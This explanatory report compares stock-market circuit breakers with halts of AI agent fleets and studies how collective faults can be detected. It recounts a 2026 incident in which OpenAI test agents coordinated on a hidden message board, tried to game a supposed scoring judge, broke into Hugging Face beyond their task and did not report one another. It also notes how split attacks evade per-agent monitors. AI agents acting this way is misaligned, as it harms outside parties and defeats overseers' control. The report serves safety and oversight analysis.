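The market-wide rules avoid this because, according to the Federal Register (2020), every US stock exchange adopted the same ones, as did FINRA, which oversees brokers and covers trading outside the exchanges. A halt in shares also stops trading in the options based on them. The price bands bind everyone through the limit up-limit down plan, which has legal force because the SEC approved it. New exchanges must join too. The SEC made joining the plan a condition of its approval for the Texas Stock Exchange, which filed to join in June 2026, according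 to an SEC notice (2026).

Even so, a market-wide halt doesn't stop all trading at once. In the four halts of March 2020, trading stopped promptly in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds and in most of the about 900,000 options series. But some options markets were slow to react to the halt message, and the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. The largest firms must now help test the halt messages at least once a year and report any message their systems can't process.

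### August 2015: when the halts themselves got in the way

On Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell heavily. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and investors can trade pieces of the fund as they would a share. Its price stays close to the value of the basket because professional traders buy the fund and sell the basket when the fund is cheaper than the basket, and do the opposite when it is more expensive. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade it. That morning many shares hadn't opened or were paused, and pauses in the funds made it risky to buy one, because the buyer might be unable to sell it. The traders pulled back from this trading, and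 one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was at one point down by more than 20%, while the index had lost only about 5%.

Every pause followed its rule, but the rules treated each security separately even though the securities' prices depended on one another. The harm resembled that of 2010, when firms paused trading one by one.

The exchanges and the SEC responded mostly by changing how trading resumes after a halt. They standardised the reopening auctions and now require other venues to wait until the listing exchange has reopened a share before trading it. The publisher of the S&P 500 also began calculating the index from trades on all exchanges, so that late openings on one exchange would distort it less.

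### March 2020: four halts of the whole market

The 2012 thresholds went unused for almost eight years. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. Three of these halts came within minutes of the market's opening, including the one on 16 March, which came one second after trading began.

The halting mechanism worked. The exchanges opened a joint conference call before each halt and kept it open until every share was trading again. All S&P 500 shares had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

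Whether the halts calmed the market is less clear. A working group of the exchanges and the industry compared trading on the four halt days with January 2020 and with other turbulent days that spring. It found that price quotes were less volatile after the halts, or at least no more volatile than before, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC called this evidence inconclusive, with good reason. Three of the halts came so early that there was little earlier trading to compare. Volatility is normally highest in the morning and then declines even without a halt, and in some securities it rose after the halt. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm, since the auctions drew about as many orders as usual.

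The index kept falling after each halt, to lows for the day of between 8% and 12.2% down. If the news justified lower prices, this wasn't a failure, because a circuit breaker is meant to give people time and can't change what shares are worth.

### January 2016: a circuit breaker that lasted four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day.

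On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5% shortly after 1 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. Only about seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index passed both thresholds again, and trading ended for the day within half an hour of the open. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The thresholds were too close together, at two percentage points apart compared with six between the first two US levels. Anyone who still held shares after the first halt therefore had reason to expect a second one that would lock them in until the next day. An advisory group to the SEC drew on this experience in 2016 when it suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%, but the exchanges and the SEC kept it at 7%.

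### Do halts attract the falls they are meant to stop?

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for what happens when traders rush to sell before a halt and thereby trigger it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Traders who would prefer to sell gradually sell earlier if a halt might stop them, so prices move more as they approach the threshold and become more likely to cross it.

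For example, suppose a trader who needs cash would lose 1% of the position's value if caught in a halt, but only 0.2% by selling at once at a worse price. Selling at once is better if the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. The sale lowers the price, which makes a halt more likely, and then traders with less urgent needs also find it better to sell. Each trader is acting reasonably, so the magnet effect is an interaction fault that the halt introduces.

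*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) models how the possibility of a halt affects trading between two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists normally borrow to hold more shares. A halt would prevent them from reducing their holdings if bad news arrived, so as the threshold approaches they sell shares to the pessimists, who pay less, and repay their loans. In the model, a circuit breaker narrows the range of prices over a day, but it also lowers the price level, raises volatility near the threshold, and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. The size of these effects depends on the model's assumptions about investors.

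Data from real markets on the magnet effect are mixed. On the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited the percentage a share could move each day, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where panic selling should appear. The 2020 working group saw no magnet effect in the US, because the index settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. That argument is stronger for the 13% threshold, since the index came within one percentage point of it on 16 March and turned back. It is weaker for the 7% threshold, because on three of the four days the index reached 7% so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush to sell. However, the index also fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, which is one more case against a strong magnet effect.

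Studies of single-share pauses disagree about what happens afterwards. Cyrille Guillaumie and colleagues at the European Union's markets regulator examined circuit breakers on European venues in 2016 and found that after halts, volatility was lower but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. The lower volatility may partly reflect timing, since halts come when volatility is extreme and some calming would follow anyway. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath addressed this problem in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) by comparing US pauses after 2010 with similar price moves that did not lead to a pause. They found that volatility and trading costs were higher after pauses, although the pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price.

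In their request for overnight bands, the members of the LULD Plan say they believe the existing bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves, but they run the system, so this isn't independent evidence. The claim is plausible in a narrow sense, because the bands prevent a $50 share from trading at a penny during the day. The case for halts is strongest as a way to prevent absurd trades and gain time, and the case that they make markets calmer is weak.

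### A market-wide halt and a kill switch

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, while a kill switch blocks new orders from one firm and cancels its unfilled ones. Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, needed a kill switch on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new software on its order-sending computers but missed one of the eight. On that machine, a signal meant for the new program started an old one that sent orders without checking whether they had already been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and soon had to merge with a competitor.

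This was an individual fault, and replacing the software on one computer would have ended it. But Knight's staff did not know which computer was responsible. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven computers where it was working correctly. This mistake gave all eight computers the fault, turning an individual fault into a common-cause one. A kill switch for the whole firm would have avoided this, because using one requires knowing only that the orders come from Knight.

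A market-wide halt would have been the wrong tool, and the S&P 500 barely moved, so nothing triggered one. Price rules for single shares were also of limited use, because prices moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, according to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight. The firm's own totals, such as the number of orders it sent or the value of the shares it had bought, would have been better triggers. SEC rules already required brokers to have controls of this kind.

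On 6 May 2010, it would have been hard to decide which accounts to shut off with a kill switch. The mutual fund's program broke no rule and worked as intended, selling about 9% of the volume. The most active accounts belonged to high-frequency traders, who made up over a third of E-mini trading from 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. They were buying as well as selling, so cutting them off would have removed buyers when the market was already running out of them.

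## What happened in 2026 when groups of AI agents had to be stopped?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company when they should have been working on a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. OpenAI ran all of these agents and could switch any of them off, so it had far more power over them than a regulator has over traders. OpenAI still took eleven days to begin stopping them, partly because the people in charge didn't know that the agents had formed a group.

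### How long the group ran

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat.

The best figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran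 GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

All times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent posts the first message on an improvised board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test run whose agents are using a board; the on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff rebuild the shared software service that held the board, which wipes it |
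| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face for the first time |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
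| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the research model and its relatives |

The group ran for 11 days and about an hour and a half from the new board to the first shutdowns, and for eight and a half days from the first leak of Hugging Face's data. The final alert led to action fairly quickly, in five and a half hours, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

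Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible, six days before OpenAI deliberately stopped any run. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

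Cutting the agents off protected Hugging Face but left the group running. By 13 July some agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access there too. This activity set off the alert that finally led to the halt.

Few of the agents ran for the whole eleven days. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, because their budgets are unlikely to have run out together. The attack then faded, which made this the most effective halt of the incident, though it may have been accidental.

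It didn't last, because the board was still there. METR saw signs that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of the earlier agents' habits. On 19 July, agents running yet another internal model reused material that the first agents had left in shared storage. METR examined only the period up to 13 July in detail, so the account of later days relies mostly on what OpenAI reported.

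### Two earlier chances to stop

OpenAI could have stopped the run that caused the alert of 27 June. Its responders had already traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and seen that the agents were using a message board. They treated this as behavior that a test of hacking ability might produce, or at least as no reason to stop the run.

The second chance came on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents crashed the shared service. The responders found that somebody had taken control of it, took it offline, repaired the flaw and started a fresh copy. These steps erased the group's means of communication, but OpenAI did not recognise that there was a group, and the responders handled the case as a break-in to one server. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board at the time or understand what the messages between agents meant, although the staff who dealt with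 the June alert had seen the board.

The first of the agents METR studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents had a new board 19 hours later. A second board, which became the main one, followed on the evening of 8 July. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

The research model was partly trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Wiping the board removed the messages but not the model's tendency to use such channels, so starting new agents with the same model achieved little.

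For these tests, OpenAI says it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Anderson writes that the company intentionally disabled its monitoring, but by OpenAI's account ordinary security monitoring stayed on and produced all three alerts. A separate system that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct was not running, because OpenAI had used it mainly for internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate, but the estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly.

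### What the agents did about one another

No agent is known to have reported the others to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it, and they didn't look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board. METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading, and warns that they made mistakes. The copies could have missed a rare report, but they probably would not have missed frequent ones.

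Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One of them noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is hard to say how often the example of others changed an agent's decision. METR had its analysis agents sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring program, while only 21 showed a wish to help their peers or the group, and 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR didn't check this classification closely. Anderson suggests that the agents were open to their peers' influence because it justified what they were already doing, which is consistent with these figures.

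A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another did not use a stolen key to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but continued with the rest of the attack.

The agents also used stop signals of their own, posting HOLD or VETO to keep others from overwriting shared files or interfering with an experiment. In one case, an agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first dropped it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

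The agents also began to authenticate such orders. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some started to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

These signals stopped individual actions but never the whole attack. Still, an agent in the middle of a forbidden project would sometimes obey a stop order from a peer. Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. An agent may therefore give up its own run readily and still work hard to keep the group's project going.

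### Was it a collective fault?

There is a good case that OpenAI faced many individual faults rather than a collective one. It had told the agents to use only the intended flaw in their target, and the 700 that attacked Hugging Face broke that instruction, often knowingly. If OpenAI had replaced each of them with an agent that kept to its task, there would have been no attack. They were at most 3.5% of the agents on the test, which numbered at least 20,000. In *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), Simon, a disaster researcher now at Microsoft, similarly prefers to describe a range of responses within the group, because some agents declined to take part or challenged their peers.

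The 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack are weaker evidence for this reading than they seem, because most of them probably never faced the choice. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined, so at most 53 did not. The other 450 or so agents that didn't join were outside that group. Since agents that arrived during the attack also tended to join quickly, most of the 450 had probably stopped before it started or arrived after it had died down.

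The way the attack spread suggests that the fault was collective. In the early morning of 11 July, only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Once one of them had confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share rose to over 90% within hours. METR believes that the agents on the board together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have achieved, however long it ran.

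There was also no obvious ringleader to remove. The agent that founded the main board was unaware that others had set one up several hours earlier. The most prominent organiser, a later agent that took over the founder's work, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active but played only a minor part in the Hugging Face attack. The coordinators stopped in the mass exit of 12 July, but so many other agents stopped at the same moment that nobody can tell whether removing the coordinators alone would have worked.

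The agents also shared the conditions that led them astray. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents also shared a false belief. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that an automated judge would read their records and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI used no such judge. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out an answer that would have passed, but they didn't dare to submit it and kept looking for ways to deceive the nonexistent judge. Newcomers read the same mistake in the board's messages.

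On balance, this was a collective fault. Most of the agents on the board would have needed replacing, and a replacement running the same model on the same impossible task would probably have joined too. It was mainly a common-cause fault, which became far more dangerous once the agents exchanged messages. It doesn't fit the definition of an interaction fault, because the agents were breaking their rules.

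OpenAI stopped the test without needing to know which agents had done what. Excluding only the agents at fault would have been slow anyway, because three investigators needed six days on site and about $400,000 worth of model use to work that out, and their findings still had gaps.

### Other groups that formed in 2026

Simon also describes a case that began in May, before the July one. OpenAI agents with timed web-research tasks took over a dormant German-language wiki about programming. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent could have used several names. Investigators could not establish whether the tasks were part of training or testing. As Simon points out, the same company developed the agents in both cases, so the May case does not independently confirm the July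 one.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on trials of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anderson's summary, the agents pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in different test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, but it shows that separate test runs can form one population if they can all write to the same public site. When an operator ends one run, its messages and accounts remain for the next.

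### The halts that the developers ordered

OpenAI widened its halts as it learned more. On 19 July it stopped one test, and by the next day it had blocked anyone from restarting it. Staff disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, which mattered because later agents had already built on what earlier ones left behind. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running, with little traffic. Even an operator that owns every agent can overlook some if it has no complete list of them.

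OpenAI allows each kind of work to resume separately, once network restrictions, monitoring and human review are in place. It is also building tools to stop all runs of a given type of work, agent or test at once. Under its new rules for the most severe alerts, staff who cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false should pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, it would have called for a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

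The next halts covered training as well as testing. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) for models it was preparing for release. The company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

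On 30 July, Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's pause in September was the broadest. The Press Trust of India traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead links the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed US government websites. The two accounts could both be right, since the September incident may have prompted a pause that the summer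 incidents had made more likely.

OpenAI said only that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company therefore sets the standard and decides whether it has met it, whereas a stock exchange announces in advance that trading will resume after 15 minutes. It is unclear whether OpenAI's pause had ended by early October.

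## How can a collective fault be detected when every agent looks normal, and can it be detected in time?

OpenAI had intended each agent in its July test to work alone, so there should have been no messages between agents. Simply counting these messages across the whole test would have revealed a problem more than two days before the first data leaked from Hugging Face.

Most collective faults are harder to spot because the activity itself is normal and only its amount or timing is abnormal. To detect them, an operator has to measure the population as well as its members, and fast enough for a halt to help.

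### Why checks on single agents miss the fault

Monitors for AI agents usually judge one piece of work at a time. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests language models that monitor other models. The monitor sees a task and the resulting solution or sequence of actions, and must decide whether it contains misbehaviour. The test scores monitors by their miss rate, the share of real misbehaviour they fail to flag, and their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases they flag. A monitor with no misses or false alarms would still pass the thousand agents that make 60 calls each and together empty a pool of 50,000, because each agent's record is correct.

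*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general problem. Safety training and output filters govern how one model responds to one input. When one model's output becomes the next model's input, small deviations can grow as they pass between models, even if every model complies with its own rules. The argument is conceptual, and the paper leaves experiments to later work.

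Deliberate attacks provide some experimental evidence that monitoring agents one at a time can miss a collective fault. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites a study in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. A detection system therefore needs a list of the population's members.

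### Five measures of a whole population

Earlier cases suggest what an operator could measure:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction rate | Actions per second or minute by all agents together | In the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds |
| Draw on a shared resource | Total use divided by supply | 60,000 calls on a pool of 50,000 is 120% |
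| Concentration | Square each model's share of the agents and add up the squares | If 95% of agents run one model and 5% another, the result is 0.905; five equal shares give 0.2 |
| Correlation of actions | How closely the agents' activity rises and falls together | All five fishing agents take 20 tons in the same month |
| Further actions per action | The average number of actions by other agents that one action sets off | A sale lowers the price, which triggers further sales |

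Transaction rate and resource use are the easiest to measure and can serve as triggers. Concentration doesn't change when a fault begins, so it can't serve as a trigger, but the operator can use it beforehand to see how many agents one bad model update could affect.

The last measure can give early warning of an interaction fault. If each action sets off m further actions on average, a single action leads to 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) actions in all. That is two when m = 0.5, ten when m = 0.9 and twenty when m = 0.95. Total activity can therefore rise fivefold, as it does between m = 0.5 and m = 0.9, although each agent has become only somewhat more responsive. At m = 1 the chain no longer dies out by itself. Measuring m is difficult because it requires working out which action caused which. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, warn that m is hard to estimate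 from event records, especially when it is close to 1, where the estimate matters most.

Bisconti and colleagues propose two measures of spread: the time an error takes to reach half the agents, and the share of agents that have adopted a risky behaviour. At OpenAI, where the attack spread to most of the agents on the board within hours, the first would have been short and the second would have risen quickly. But someone must first decide which behaviour counts as risky, which isn't necessary when counting messages or calls.

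### What correlation does to the average

Correlation is the measure that checks on single agents are least able to reveal. Let σ² be the variance of each agent's daily number of calls, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in step. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances gives the variance of the average:

(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

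With n = 1,000 agents and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.2, the variance of the group's average is 0.2008σ², about 200 times the 0.001σ² for independent agents. Each agent's own variance is σ² in both cases.

Suppose the thousand agents make an average of 40 calls a day each, with a standard deviation of 10, and share the pool of 50,000 calls. The pool runs out if the average across agents exceeds 50 on any day. If the agents are independent, that average has a standard deviation of 0.32 calls, so this practically never happens. With ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 4.5 calls, and if the average follows a normal distribution, the pool runs out on about one day in 78. On such a day, a typical agent makes about 50 calls, one standard deviation above its own mean. Each agent makes at least that many on about one day in six, so 50 calls would not normally set off an alarm on individual agents.

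In this respect, a thousand correlated agents behave like about five independent ones (1/0.2008 ≈ 5), and so would a million.

An operator doesn't have to compare all 499,500 pairs of agents to find ρ. If V is the variance of the group's average over many days, the formula above gives

ρ = (nV/σ² − 1)/(n − 1).

In the example, V is 20.08 and σ² is 100, so ρ = (200.8 − 1)/999 = 0.2.

V can be high without a fault. Agents that serve office workers, for example, will all be busy at ten in the morning and idle at night, so the operator should look for a change from the usual pattern. V also takes a long time to estimate accurately. With 30 days of normally distributed data, the typical error is still about 26%. Correlation is therefore better used to warn that large swings are possible. On the day of a swing, the total is a more useful trigger.

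### The risk that remains in a large fleet

Nagaraj, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Board, apply this kind of reasoning to fleets of AI agents in more detail. Their August 2026 paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. It draws on the mathematics bank supervisors use for loans that may all go bad in the same recession.

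In their basic model, the harm from agent k is L = aJ + ξ. Here J is a shock to the shared model, equal to M with probability p and zero otherwise, and a is the agent's exposure to it. The agent's own bad luck, ξ, is independent of the other agents. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

As the fleet grows, the agents' individual bad luck averages out to its mean, μ, but the shock doesn't. If the average exposure is 1 and the shock is no more likely than the tail being measured, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches

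Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

where 1 − τ is the size of the tail. Nagaraj and Lee use M = 1, p = 0.03, μ = 0.15 and a tail of 5%. Of the worst 5% of cases, three-fifths contain the shock, so the average harm in them is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an overall average of 0.18. Their simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

This result depends little on the details of the model. When a shock hits every agent, adding more agents does not average it out. The likelihood and size of such shocks remain unknown. The numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure or none, which is too few to estimate p.

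They conclude that operators should limit their dependence on any single model. By the same formula, if half the agents ran a second model with its own independent shock, also of probability 0.03, the expected shortfall would fall only from 0.75 to 0.66. Ten equally common models would reduce it to 0.32. The average harm stays at 0.18 in each case, so diversity makes disasters smaller but failures more frequent. These figures assume that different models fail independently, which is doubtful given how similar their outputs can be.

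Nagaraj and Lee then show that agents could have a common risk even if each ran a different model. In this version, each agent also passes on a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). A constant λ raises average harm but creates no extra risk of a bad day in a large fleet. That extra risk arises when λ increases under stress. With λ at 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 in stressed times, average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.375, and the expected shortfall is 0.29 even though no shock hits any shared component.

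Nagaraj and Lee say it is a conjecture that AI agents follow their peers more under stress. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals. That suggests a low λ. But models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, and nobody has run the experiment under time pressure or with conflicting information.

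A shared shock, a fault that spreads from agent to agent, and a general tendency to imitate peers all make the fleet's total swing more than it would if the agents acted independently. An operator who sees only totals can tell that something collective is happening, but not which of the three is causing it. The operator can halt the fleet without knowing the cause, but needs to know it to make a repair. To find out, the operator would have to change something deliberately, such as which agents can message each other, and see whether the swings shrink.

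Nagaraj and Lee also suggest a check for risks the operator isn't measuring, which compares two estimates of the fleet's risk. The first comes from the fleet's design, such as what each agent is allowed to do and how good the safeguards are. The second comes from observable quantities such as concentration, the number of steps between human checks, and how freely agents can contact one another. If the two estimates keep disagreeing, some channel is missing from the measurements. In their simulation, the observable quantities explained 95% of the variation in risk when they covered every channel and 53% when one was hidden. The test is sensible in principle, but it needs records of real incidents across a fleet, which few operators have.

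### Why more monitors may not help

The paper next considers how to control risk. It models several monitors watching a single agent, not a population. Its results apply to a population only if the monitors watch the population's aggregate state, such as its total activity and resource use, and that state behaves roughly as the single agent does in the model.

In the model, the agent has a risk level with two or three components, such as how often a coding agent deletes things and how many systems it can reach. The level fluctuates around a normal value. At an unknown time, the agent may switch to a violating mode, which pushes the level steadily in one direction. The monitors take noisy readings only at regular intervals.

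Some changes in behavior don't affect any monitor's readings. Suppose every monitor counts the files that a coding agent deletes, but none records where they were. If an agent that normally deletes ten scratch files an hour starts deleting ten files an hour from the main product instead, the count stays the same. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the change, nor would taking readings more often or more precisely, but adding one monitor that records the location would.

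This conclusion assumes that the violation changes only the average level. If the new behaviour also made deletions more irregular, the monitors could detect that. The conclusion also assumes that the unseen change never affects anything the monitors do measure. If it does, they will detect it, but late.

Monitors that each compare one agent with its own past will also miss correlation among agents, however many or accurate the monitors are, because each agent's mean and variance are unchanged. Somebody has to combine the monitors' records to detect it.

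Monitors can share a fault just as agents can. If their errors have correlation r, the variance of their average reading follows the earlier formula, with r in place of ρ. When r = 0.5, five monitors reduce the error variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and fifty reduce it only to 51%. Detection is still possible, but adding monitors can't make it much faster. Bisconti and colleagues make the same point about AI supervisors, which may inherit the biases of the agents they watch if both run on the same model. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents ran the same risk because it relied partly on one of the models under suspicion.

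Using monitors of different kinds is the natural answer, but it conflicts with protecting against compromised monitors. A single Byzantine monitor can shift an average by any amount. Taking the median prevents this as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised, and the added delay is modest. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that, with many independent monitors and normally distributed errors, the median has π/2, or about 1.57, times the variance of the average, so gathering enough evidence takes about 57% longer.

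Taking the median can do much more harm when the monitors really differ. Suppose four monitors read the same activity log and a fifth watches network traffic. An attacker forges the log, so four monitors report 0 while the fifth reports 10. The average is 2, which may be enough to raise an alarm, but the median is 0 because it ignores the only correct report. W-MSR does the same to a lone working sensor in a faulty swarm. One solution is to take the median only within each group of similar monitors and investigate when any group raises an alarm, although this produces more false alarms.

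A safeguard that keeps the outcome normal can hide the fault from monitors. If the online service rejects every call after the 50,000th, a monitor that counts successful calls will never record more than 50,000, even when the agents attempt 60,000. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring attempted actions, before any safeguard blocks them.

### How fast detection has to be

Monitoring helps only if detection and reaction together take less time than the harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average time to detect a violation is

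Δ/2 + Δ ln(1/α)/D,

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the false-alarm level the operator accepts, and D is the amount of evidence in each reading. The first term is the average wait for the next reading. The second is the number of readings needed, multiplied by the time between them.

Their example is a trading agent whose borrowing rises gradually towards a limit. It starts 2 units below the limit and moves 0.1 units closer per second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. With α = 0.001 and D = 0.2, the monitors need about 35 readings to detect the problem. At ten readings a second, they detect it in 3.5 seconds and the brake takes effect 0.05 seconds later, well before the agent reaches the limit. At one reading every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes. The longest interval that works is about 0.57 seconds, but it leaves no margin for random movement, which would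 carry the agent over the limit in at least half of such cases.

The formula is approximate. In the paper's simulation, actual delays differed from it by about 14%, though they grew with the alarm threshold as predicted. The formula also assumes that a violation lasts. An agent that repeatedly misbehaves for two seconds and then stops could do damage without the monitors ever collecting enough evidence to raise an alarm.

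Several monitors can take readings in turn instead of all at once. With ten monitors on a ten-second cycle, this cuts the longest unwatched gap from ten seconds to one. It doesn't change the average time needed to gather evidence, because the number of readings per second stays the same. A fixed schedule is predictable, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend shifting the time of each reading by a small random amount.

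When a person has to approve the halt, the decision often takes longer than the detection. Suppose a mistaken change to a shared instruction makes a thousand customer-service agents each pay out one wrong $20 refund a minute. The company loses $20,000 a minute and can afford to lose $500,000, so it has 25 minutes to stop them. A monitor checks the current refund rate every five minutes and raises an alarm after two abnormal readings in a row. An employee then takes 15 minutes to confirm the problem. To halt the agents, the company lets their payment permissions lapse, which takes up to five minutes.

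| Arrangement | Detection (at most) | Decision | Delivery (at most) | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 min | 15 min | 5 min | 30 min | $600,000 |
| Readings every minute | 2 min | 15 min | 5 min | 22 min | $440,000 |
| Automatic halt | 10 min | 0 min | 5 min | 15 min | $300,000 |
| Both changes | 2 min | 0 min | 5 min | 7 min | $140,000 |

The first arrangement is too slow, although each step seems quick. Either change alone meets the limit. The automatic halt saves more time, but it also stops the agents on false alarms.

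### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible event?

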